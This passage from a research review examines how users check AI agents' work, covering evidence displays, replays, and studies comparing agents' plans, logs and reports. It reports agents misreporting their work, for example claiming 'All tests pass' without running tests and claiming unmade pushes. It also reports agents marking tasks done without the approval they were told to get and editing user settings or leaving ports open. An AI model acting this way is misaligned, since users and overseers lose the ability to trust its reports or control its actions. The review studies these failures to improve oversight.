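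In the recordings, people using the ordinary display often went back and forth between the agent's answer and their own browser, and some started the task over. With HANSEL, they nearly always went to the selected pages first, and in half of the successful checks they never left the program. Some used the pages as a starting point for their own search. Others checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were right, just as people had with the flowcharts. Well-presented evidence may therefore reassure people, as check marks can.

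### What the agent assumed, skipped or did not find

Six participants in the comparison of designs praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant liked seeing the other possible options, because citations alone lead the reader to follow the agent's reasoning. Another ranked Specification first because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find", while the other designs made the agent seem more confident than was justified.

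An ordinary history lacks this kind of information, and users notice its absence. In the later experiment, every participant thought that on at least one task the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Users can check a price on a screenshot in seconds, but they have to do their own search to find out whether the agent overlooked a cheaper fund or a better source.

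*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. A history of those runs would list the files the agent opened, but the reader would notice a missing one only if she had a list of the files it was supposed to read. A list of requirements therefore helps, provided that the items are ticked using evidence other than the agent's own account.

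HANSEL's design exposes one such gap. When asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, an agent answered from its model's training and visited no page to find the bar. A display of evidence pages would be empty in this case, which a reader would probably notice, but it would not reveal that an agent had read one page and missed a better one.

Agents also consider options that they don't pursue. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, had an agent investigate research questions for 14 researchers, in unattended runs of about 84 minutes. On average, the agent put off 22 directions per run and ruled out six. The ordinary chat log recorded all of them, but participants could hardly find them there. When a second display showed them beside the directions the agent had pursued, participants' median rating of how well they could see its decisions rose from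 3.8 to 6.0 out of 7. Eight participants treated the unpursued directions as ideas for further work.

Both displays contained the same information, so the gain came from its arrangement. But participants rated their own understanding, and the researchers planted no errors for them to find. Confidence and accuracy diverged in the other experiments, so these participants might not have caught more of the agent's mistakes. The display could also show a dropped option only if the agent had recorded dropping it. Ana's agent never considered that "refundable" might exclude the Saver, so it had no rejected option to show.

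People rather than agents wrote the assumptions in the Magentic-UI studies. A human annotator can notice that the agent picked the most common breed of dog, even if the agent never remarked on it. A product would need software that notices such things, and Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight current models do this for coding work. They used three tests:

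| What the model had to find | A counterpart in Ana's errand | Weakest to strongest model | Strongest with grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in the code that the instructions left open | Picking second class when she hadn't said | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Behaviour that departs from the instructions although the existing tests pass | Treating free date changes as refundable | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.73 |
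| The decision in a real session to which the user later objected | Buying the Saver | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.52 |

Two other language models assigned the scores, which run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the best score after the researchers' software had sorted the code or session log into behaviours, each linked to its source. This sorting helped most models, but even the strongest missed or misdescribed a large share of what the researchers had planted or users had complained about.

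These results suggest an automatic list of assumptions would have gaps where a handmade one did not. Two participants in the Magentic-UI experiment already thought the overview was probably missing something when a run listed few assumptions or none. Other users might take a short list to mean that the agent had assumed little. An incomplete list could then reassure people just as a wrong check mark does, although no study has tested this.

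Evidence is harder to find in longer sessions. Sun and colleagues sorted the real coding sessions by length and checked how often three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence for the disputed decision. Working from the plain record, the models did so in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. Grouping the evidence raised the figure for the longest sessions to about 53%. People are also least likely to read the longest sessions in full.

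## Replays and visual maps of a run

A replay would let Ana see the fare page as it looked when the agent clicked "Saver" and judge the click for herself, if she stopped at that screen. Much of the research on replays is about getting viewers to the right moment.

### How software builds a replay

A replay starts from the log of the run. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, give a compact definition for VibeTrace, their viewer for the coding agent OpenCode. A run is a sequence of events, and each event has five parts:

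e = (a, s, o, t, r)

Here a is the action, s is the state in which the agent took it, o is the output, t is the execution time and r is the resulting state. In Ana's errand, one event would contain the click on "Saver", the fare page, the page the site sent back, the time, and a booking that now includes the Saver fare. For a browser agent, the software also saves screenshots or video and matches them to the events by timestamp, so clicking on an event shows the matching picture.

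A long run can produce hundreds of events, so the software groups them. VibeTrace sorts OpenCode's actions into 12 types, such as searching, writing and running a command, and puts the actions of each subtask on one card. Users can then jump to a card, a failed action or a newly visited page. But if a language model names the groups, a name like "Select refundable fare" could mislead Ana just as the flowchart would.

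A text history describes what the agent did. A replay also preserves what was on the screen, including anything the agent overlooked, but takes longer to go through. Designers have tried several forms:

| Form | What the viewer gets | Ana's errand |
|---|---|---|
| Full playback | Every recorded screen, in order | The fare page appears for a few seconds |
| Selected moments | A handful of clips or screenshots | The fare page appears only if the software picks it |
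| Timeline | Every event, placed by time | The click on "Saver" is one mark among many |
| Branching map | Actions as linked points, some of which can start a new branch | She could return to the fare page and have the agent choose again |

### Picking the moments that matter

Researchers were already selecting key moments when most agents they studied played games or drove simulated cars. These agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Such an agent often learns a function Q(s, a), its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used this function to score how much a moment matters:

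I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum cover all the actions available in that situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and his expected score is 900 points if he goes left and 880 if he goes right. The importance is then 20. If a ghost is just to his right, the values might be 900 and 100, and the importance is 800.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm ran each agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, dropping the least important whenever it found a more important one. Each moment became a short clip of 40 consecutive game states, so viewers could see what led up to the decision and what followed. The five most important moments may look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each candidate with the most similar clip already chosen and can replace only that clip.

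Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants recruited online watched clips of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents if they picked the better one. In the first experiment, 40 people judged agents from HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and clips from the start of play. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents.

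In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

The opening clips were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst. They often described the best agent's early moves as risky. Users who play a recording from the beginning and stop when they run out of time may be misled in the same way.

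People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the second experiment, they chose better agents after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out, so they can't tell whether they have seen enough.

Newer methods are still compared with *HIGHLIGHTS*. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, used it as the baseline for text summaries. But *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that clips of a good agent and a mediocre one can look the same, because agents of very different ability may act alike in the moments that both consider most important.

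### Critical states in a driving simulator

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had a similar idea. They define a critical state as a situation in which it matters a great deal which action the agent takes, and they give two ways to find one:

entropy of the agent's choice of action in s < t

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

In both formulas, t is a threshold that the designer sets. Entropy is low when the agent nearly always picks the same action. The other formula resembles the one in HIGHLIGHTS but compares the best action with the average instead of the worst, so a single very bad action affects the result less. Huang and colleagues found this formula more reliable in practice.

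Researchers trained two programs to steer a simulated car on a highway. The programs crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the one with less training failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other mastered. Sixty online participants, in three groups of 20, saw either ten critical states of each program, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen situations. The participants rated how likely they would be to take the wheel in various situations.

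People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker program than from the better one, while the other two groups did not distinguish between them. Their trust ratings also favoured the better program, but that difference was not statistically significant. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either program. Seeing the critical states therefore helped people tell the programs apart but also made them more trusting overall, which was not clearly justified given how often both programs crashed.

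### Asking viewers about each decision

A viewer can watch the right clip without thinking about it. After-Action Review for AI is meant to prevent this by asking viewers, for each of the agent's decisions they want to assess, what happened, why they think it happened, and what should change. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted it from a method that some military organizations use to assess people.

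In two studies of the process by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants reported that it helped them organize their thoughts and consider the agent from many angles. When the explanations included the agent's predictions of what would happen next, participants could also show that some were false.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared people who used the AAR/AI process with people who did not. Those who used it found more of the faults in the agent's reasoning, and with greater precision. Their precision suggests that they were not simply flagging more things as faults.

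### What carries over to language-model agents

The importance formula can't be applied directly to an ordinary language-model agent, which has no Q-values to subtract. The agent's certainty about its next action could in principle replace them, since the entropy definition needs only the action probabilities. But Huang and colleagues trained their agents to act at random wherever the choice made little difference. Without such training, which language-model agents usually lack, an agent may be nearly certain all the time, so that every state looks critical. Ana's agent may have been as sure about closing a cookie notice as about choosing a fare.

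Even with Q-values, an agent's own estimates of importance would be a poor guide to its misunderstandings. Ana's agent treated both fares as refundable, so it compared them only on price, €41 against €64. A selection based on its estimates could easily have skipped the fare page and picked the payment. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognize the states people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. A product could also use signals from outside the agent, such as payments, deletions, or pages that contain words from the user's request. Searching for "refund" would have found Ana's fare page.

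Ana's question about her ticket also differs from the one participants answered in the studies. They judged which of two agents was better overall, which is close to deciding whether to use an agent again. A clip of the agent's most important decision over 50 games shows little about the result of one task. Amir and Amir warn that video, which suits robots and cars, may not suit a virtual assistant.

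The After-Action Review questions transfer more easily because they depend on the viewer, not on how the agent works. At each choice, Ana could ask what the agent picked, why, and what she would have picked. But asking this at all fourteen steps would be tedious, so she would still need help deciding which steps to stop at.

### Four displays for current agents

Researchers have recently tested several displays of finished runs with users. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shows agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline of how long it spent on each part of the task, its commands and its files. VibeTrace draws the run as a map in which bigger points mark steps that took longer and failed actions are red.

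TraceView (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) displays the runs of bug-fixing agents as graphs of thoughts, actions and results. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) presents AgentTrace, a mock-up for agents such as OpenClaw that work on a person's own computer. It has five views: a timeline, a map of the files and other resources the agent touched, the permissions it used, the reason for each action, and a list of lasting changes.

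| Display | Participants | Compared with | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 people | Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer for the same agent | Speed and accuracy in finding facts about a run | 90 s against 145 s per question, 93% against 80% correct |
| VibeTrace | 20 people with coding-agent experience | OpenCode's own text log | Speed and accuracy on what happened, where it failed and why | 44 s against 100 s per question, 95% against 76% correct |
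| TraceView | 5 computer science researchers | Nothing | Opinions | Median 5 out of 5 for "more efficient than raw logs" |
| AgentTrace | 12 people with varied technical experience | A chat-style summary with a simplified log | Correct answers, risky actions found, ratings | 85% against 61% correct, 3.8 against 2.1 risky actions found out of 5 |

The 38% saving reported for AgentGUI is in the time people needed to look something up. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as which files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time, and the researchers told them where to look. The largest savings were on questions about files and time, which AgentGUI shows in separate views. At the measured speeds, answering all the questions about one run would take about 22 minutes with AgentGUI and 35 with the dashboard. Participants also found the work less demanding and less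 frustrating with AgentGUI. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from a low score of 50% with the dashboard.

Looking things up is useful to someone who already has a question. Ana doesn't wonder whether the Saver is refundable, because she read in the final report that it was.

VibeTrace's test came closer to measuring whether people can find an agent's mistakes. The researchers took ten extracts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question for each, about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each participant answered five questions with the map and five with the text log, and got about one more right with the map. The red marks probably helped with errors, but the software can mark an action red only if a command or tool call fails. Ana's agent clicked a working button and received a valid ticket, so nothing in her run would be red.

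A red mark can also point to something harmless. In one example, a user asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the result as a web page, then found three red errors on the map. One was a temporary limit on web searches that did not affect the result. The other two had stopped the agent from producing the page, because it lacked permission to write files. The user opened the errors but took this explanation from the summary at the end of the run, without tracing it through the map. Yan and colleagues had interviewed 12 developers before building the system, and several doubted such summaries because they often describe claimed actions without evidence.

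The five researchers who tested TraceView rated it in a survey, which did not measure whether they understood a run any better. Most of the ratings were high, but one researcher gave the lowest possible score on whether the graph could be interpreted without guessing. The graph also depends on people first analysing the run and labelling the links between steps, for instance as a "misinterpretation" when the agent draws the wrong conclusion from a failed test. In earlier research, labelling about 14,000 such links in 120 runs took months. A reader sees the misinterpretation only if somebody has already found it, so the tool is better suited to studying errors than to catching them.

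### Permissions, touched files and lasting changes

Peng and Li gave participants three finished runs in which the agent had done what the user asked but had also done something questionable. In one, it got a Python project running but also edited the user's command-line settings. In another, it automated a task but left a network port open and a process running in the background. Participants had to say what the agent had done, identify the risky actions, and explain what they would inspect or undo.

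With the summary and the simplified log, people noticed obvious actions such as installing software but often missed the edited settings and the open port. AgentTrace improved their answers on every measure, and the score for planning a clean-up rose from 1.6 to 3.4 out of 4. One participant said of the ordinary summary, "I just knew the task worked." Of the four tests, this one gives the best evidence that a display can help people judge what an agent did.

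The study still can't show that people judged more accurately overall. Every run contained something risky, and the researchers reported how many of the planted actions people identified but not how many harmless actions they flagged by mistake. AgentTrace can also highlight potentially risky actions, and part of the gain may come from that highlighting. If so, people might be just as suspicious of a harmless action that was highlighted.

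The "calibrated trust" score, which rose from 3.3 to 5.2 out of 7, is self-rated. Participants' confidence in judging whether the agent was safe also rose, from 3.1 to 5.4. The paper doesn't split these ratings by whether participants judged correctly, so some of the rise may be false reassurance. Each participant saw the same three runs with both displays, so what they learned from the first could have helped them with the second.

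The published p-values, which estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce differences at least this large, look too small. For confidence in judging safety, the reported test statistic of 68 from 12 people corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, but the paper gives 0.004. By the same calculation, the gains in correct answers, risky actions found and clean-up planning would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

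The mock-up also assumed that the software had recorded everything relevant. A working version would need to detect changes to files, settings and background processes independently of the agent's own reports. Peng and Li describe the data this would require, but they did not test collecting it from a live agent.

### Restarting from a chosen step

In VibeTrace, a user can fork a run by selecting an earlier action and giving a new instruction, which starts a new branch from that point. The agent keeps the conversation and work up to the fork, and the map shows the old and new branches side by side.

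One user had an agent build a small web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style he didn't like. He forked the run just before the agent began writing the application and told it to settle the design first. The agent asked him several questions about style and then built a version he preferred. Forking the run kept the earlier discussion of what the application should do, which he would have had to repeat in a new session.

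Eight experienced users tried the whole system on two coding tasks and later in their own work. They gave it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and six of them spent most of their time in the panel with the map. The researchers did not compare forking with starting again or with simply asking the agent to fix its mistake, so it isn't known whether forking saves time or improves results.

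A separate automated test used forks without people. When a benchmark's checking program found that a solution had failed, the software forked the run and told the agent to look for the cause more carefully. The system then turned the corrections into reusable instructions. On 20 new tasks, each run five times, agents with these instructions succeeded in 68 of 100 runs, compared with 65 without them, and used fewer tokens. But the checking program detected every failure in this test, whereas a user has to notice a mistake before she can fork.

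Forking is also safer for code than for errands. An agent can usually return to an earlier version of a file, but going back three steps on a map doesn't cancel a train ticket Ana has already bought. If she forked from the fare page after the payment, the agent might buy the Flex ticket correctly and leave her with two tickets.

### Wrong actions and missing ones

A replay is most useful when the agent did something visibly wrong. If it opened the wrong website, picked the wrong date or put the wrong item in the basket, the replay should show it, as long as the software captured that moment. AgentTrace's map of touched resources could also reveal extra actions, such as changes to files outside the project folder, even if the agent left them out of its report.

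Like a text history, a replay has nothing to show where the agent skipped a step or never opened a source. An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that people are not good at noticing what is missing. They recruited 72 people online to judge programs that play Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Participants first looked at six situations and agreed that only two were critical. Some then saw sets of situations that the program supposedly treated as critical, which the researchers had made by hand. One set was correct, one included a wrong action, and one left out a kind of situation that participants had just called critical. Other participants saw situations that weren't critical, or only learned that the program won 95% of its games.

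A wrong action significantly lowered people's trust, their willingness to use the program, and their belief that it could manage without help. Leaving out a situation did not significantly lower any of these ratings compared with the correct set. People who saw the incomplete set said somewhat more often that they would take control, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Because Pong is simple, people may also have assumed the program could handle what they hadn't seen.

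Checking a run against a list of requirements can expose omissions, and Zhao and colleagues automated this in AgentGUI. A language model acting as a manager breaks the task into requirements, checks each one against the log and the files, and sends the agent back if something is missing. In their test, agents had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient record. After one check, the share of runs that produced all 15 rose from 44% to 78% for one small model and from 92% to 98% for a stronger one. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt, and the scoring program checked only that the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

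A replay could apply the same principle by showing the steps of the approved plan, or the user's requirements, next to the recorded events, with a visible gap where nothing matches. Ana would then see no event beside "check that the fare is refundable." As with the green check marks, though, something other than the agent would have to do the matching.

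## How closely plans and reports match what the agent did

Ana's agent planned to pick the cheapest refundable fare and later reported that it had booked her a refundable ticket. The plan and the report agree, but the agent wrote both, and the log shows that it clicked "Saver" instead. Anyone who judges an agent's work by its plans and reports needs to know how well they match the log. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because some developers publish complete records of their sessions.

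### Three records and four measures

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions ran in Claude Code. From each session, the researchers took the agent's stated plans, the log of its tool calls, and its final message to the developer, which they treated as its report.

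To compare the written plans and reports with the tool calls, the researchers sorted all three into the same six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. A language model split the plans and reports into single steps and claims. Simple rules then gave each step or claim a type based on its wording, and each tool call a type based on the tool and command.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a date bug. The agent says it will read the settings file, change the date function and run the tests. It then reads two files, changes the function, reads a third file and changes the function again. It never runs the tests, but reports, "I fixed the date function and ran the tests." The three sequences are:

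Plan P: read, write, execute

Log L: read, read, write, read, write

Report R: write, execute

In the formulas below, |P| is the number of steps in the plan, and likewise for L and R. LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (log entries that match a claim) / |L|

Recoverability = 2 × (guessed actions that are in the log) / (guessed actions + |L|)

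Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in the planned order. Here the log contains "read, write" but no "execute", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Omission is the share of the log that the report leaves out. The agent never ran the tests, and each claim can match at most one log entry, so only one of the five entries matches a claim and omission is 0.80.

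To compute recoverability, a language model is given only the report and lists the actions the report implies. Here it would list a write and an execute. One of those is among the five logged actions, so recoverability is 2 × 1 / (2 + 5), or 0.29. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. The plan contains both reported actions in order and the log contains one of them, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

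| Measure | Date bug example | Sessions measured | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.33 | 2,646 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Omission | 0.80 | 5,115 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Recoverability | 0.29 | 5,289 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Repair | 0.50 | 2,327 | 0.11 | 0 |

The number of sessions differs because the agent didn't always state a plan or write a usable report.

### What reports leave out

On average, reports mentioned about one action in eleven (an omission of 0.91). A model reading only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, as measured by the recoverability score.

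Both figures depend heavily on the length of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims can cover at most 7% of a log with 59 entries. A claim such as "I updated all twelve test files" would still count as covering one action. Recoverability has a similar limit. A reader who correctly infers one action from each of the four claims scores only 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out this limit for an alternative version of the repair measure, but they don't apply it to recoverability.

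A report can reasonably leave actions out, since one that covered every action would be as long as the log. In the web runs that Zhang and colleagues annotated, only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. Which actions the agent leaves out matters more than how many. But the omission measure counts an unmentioned file search the same as an unmentioned command that is hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder. Of the 355,942 tool calls, 1,148 matched a pattern for such commands, but the researchers didn't measure how often reports mentioned them.

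An agent's decisions can matter as much as its deletions. Suh and colleagues describe a hypothetical research run in which the agent narrows six model families to two and adopts a scoring threshold that excludes partly correct answers. Someone reading only the findings would not know how much they depended on those choices.

A sparse report is also a poor warning sign. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a statistically significant difference but one too small to notice. How much could be recovered from a report was unrelated to how far the agent had strayed from its plan.

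About 63% of the claims were about actions, 32% were about outcomes, and 5% were about things the agent had not done. Users most need to check claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", but they can rarely confirm these directly from a list of actions.

### Why there is no count of false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the log. Rules settled 45% of the claims, for example by finding a file the agent had named, and a language model judged nearly all the others. Together, the two methods classed 35% of claims as unsupported.

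To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of its claims by hand without seeing its verdicts:

| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| Person found support | 29 | 7 |
| Person found no support | 37 | 26 |

The person and the model agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model was also lenient. It credited the agent in 37 cases where the person found no support, and made the opposite mistake in only seven. The researchers therefore conclude only that the true share is probably higher than the 35%.

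A person who judged a sample of the claims by hand found no support for 64% of them, but that doesn't supply the missing figure either. The sample isn't representative, because the researchers drew it from each of the model's verdict categories and included only claims that the rules couldn't settle. An unsupported claim could also be true, since a developer might have run the tests outside the session.

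A second manual check, this time of the steps the model had extracted from plans, had better results. The agent had stated 81% of the 171 extracted steps, and the combined score for precision and completeness passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched test files. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its last command only displayed their status. Others gave figures, such as 62 new tests, with no supporting evidence in the log.

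In Ana's report, the agent claims it booked a refundable ticket. The log contains a matching payment, and only the word "refundable" is wrong. A checker that looked only for a matching action would mark the whole claim as supported.

### False progress reports that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 extracted the episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and confirmed 93%.

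In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its work, typically by claiming success or completion too early. One developer asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature worked, but when the developer tried it, it failed because a database column was missing. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

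The 22.6% is a share of complaints, so we can't use it to estimate how many reports are false. Tang and colleagues didn't count accurate reports, and they couldn't find false reports that nobody noticed.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share involving misreporting rose. Agents' reports didn't necessarily get worse, because the number of misreporting episodes per message may still have fallen. Misreporting was also more common in command-line sessions (26.7% of episodes) than in code editors (20.4%), and command-line sessions made up more of the data in later months. The misreporting share rose within each setting, but neither increase was statistically significant.

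The two studies' findings are not fully independent, because 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions come from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed.

### Reports that resemble an abandoned plan

In the SWE-chat sessions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. How far an agent strayed from its plan had no visible connection with whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.0, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). An agent often learns something while working that makes a planned step unnecessary, so abandoning a step can be the right choice.

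Overall, reports resembled the plan no more than they resembled the log, and the median repair score was zero. But the score rose as agents strayed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports were slightly closer to the log when agents followed their plans, and closer to the plan when agents strayed furthest from it. In the date bug example, the agent skipped the planned tests but reported running them, so a developer who compared the report with the plan would have found nothing wrong.

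Another possible explanation is that the rules may have misclassified some plans and reports, because they sorted these by wording but sorted the log by commands. Suppose an agent plans to "update the tests", does so, and reports that it "updated the tests". If the rules treat the word "tests" as a sign of execution, they would classify the plan and the report as "execute" but correctly classify the log as "write". The agent would then appear to have abandoned its plan and written a report that matched the plan instead of its actions. Such mistakes would raise both divergence and repair, and the researchers' hand checks didn't cover this sorting.

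Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences left 95% of the effect, so length explains little of it. The measure is coarse, though, because a report with four claims can produce only a few different scores. I think the drift toward the plan is plausible but not established. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich add that the drift doesn't show intent to mislead.

### Whether coding agents follow a plan they are given

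Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied agents that received a plan instead of writing their own. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. They ran it with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan, which is part of the agent's built-in instructions, has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it, and validate the fix with tests. The researchers compared this plan with seven variations:

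| Plan setting | Effect on the number of bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Lower for all four models, slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, sharply for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Lower, most of all for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No validation phase | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, much lower for the DeepSeek models |
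| Summary of changes added | Little changed, except for a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fix before reproducing the bug | Moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, 196 against 191 for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four models |

They scored how well each run followed its plan by combining three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

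Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the fix without any tests scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is 0.63.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small almost always went through all four phases in order but added other work. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction when a bug was easy. The DeepSeek models frequently skipped phases or took them out of order. With a reminder every five steps, average compliance ranged from 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1's failed runs to 0.92 for Devstral-small's successful ones. Compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, but that comparison uses only 31 tasks.

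Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed much of the standard sequence even without a plan, probably because they had learned it in training. An agent may therefore appear to follow the user's plan when it is doing what it would have done anyway. Even when the researchers told Devstral-small to fix the bug before reproducing it, it often reproduced the bug first.

Runs that followed the plan more closely weren't always more successful. Successful runs followed it significantly more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in its failed runs, because it kept closer to the plan on hard bugs. Each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it had no plan, though just 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In those cases, the plan had led the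 model to write a faulty test for the bug, which it then repeatedly failed to satisfy.

### What a user gets by approving a plan

Neither study tested plans that a person had read and approved. Liu and colleagues used a general plan that came with the software, and the SWE-chat plans were whatever the agent wrote. But an approved plan usually reaches the model in the same form, as text among its instructions, and the agent can still depart from it. The most common complaint in Tang and colleagues' study, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some developers had told the agent to get their approval before marking tasks as done, but it marked them without approval.

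So a user who approves a plan can expect the agent to take roughly that approach, but should not assume that it has carried out every step. Ana loses nothing if the agent searches for trains in a different order, but if it skips "ask before paying", she loses the chance to stop the purchase. Software can enforce that step by blocking payments until she answers. It can't easily enforce "check that the fare is refundable", so Ana has to look for evidence that the agent did it. Progress marks on the plan are weak evidence if the agent sets them itself, as it does in the Excel prototype.

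Even an agent that follows its plan perfectly can make a mistake. Ana's agent searched for trains, picked a fare, asked before paying and bought the ticket, all in the planned order. By the measures in these studies, it followed the plan exactly, even though it made a mistake within one of the steps.

### Linking claims to evidence

If users can't rely on an agent's report, the software could show the evidence for each claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend displaying the report together with the plan and the log, and treating claims about outcomes separately. A claim such as "all tests pass" would link to the test run that confirmed it, and the software would mark the claim if no such run existed.

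*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that draws such links for sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tool first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A language model then groups these records into units of work and larger phases, and labels the connections between them. A command "produces" a file, a change is "checked by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the report, follow the links to a file or test result, and open the original record.

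In one of their two case studies, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The agent reported one passing test run at the end. The graph showed that an earlier run had tested the main behaviour, and that the agent had later added a safeguard for missing points in the network, with its own test, so a reviewer could see which test covered which part of the code.

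Kim and colleagues reviewed both sessions themselves. They didn't test the tool with other readers or plant false claims. They acknowledge that the language model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records accessible.

The failed hand check on the SWE-chat claims suggests how LEDGER's links could mislead. If the model that draws them is as lenient as the one in that study, it might link "all tests pass" to a search through the test files, making the claim look better supported than it would without a link. A stronger model or better instructions might avoid this, but nobody has measured how many of the links are correct.

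Researchers have measured this for HANSEL, the tool that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer. Two annotators judged 446 of its 532 highlighted passages (84%) valid. In some of the others, the model had treated its own reasoning as text from the page. HANSEL is also the only one of these tools that researchers have tested on people judging right and wrong answers. It made them faster but not reliably more accurate.

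Atlas links an agent's findings to the decisions that produced them and to the research goal. In the same self-rated study, participants also reported connecting the agent's work to the goal with less effort.

Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the model's judgments with links that software can establish for certain, such as which command changed a file or whether a test run succeeded. That would catch a report of tests the agent never ran. It would help Ana less, because the click on "Saver" and the payment both happened.

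## How much of the record people read, and when reading pays

Links from a report to its evidence help only people who follow them. If an agent wrongly reports that it booked Ana's refundable ticket, she can find the error only by opening the history, the replay or the ticket itself. Many users don't check, and those who do may check the wrong thing.

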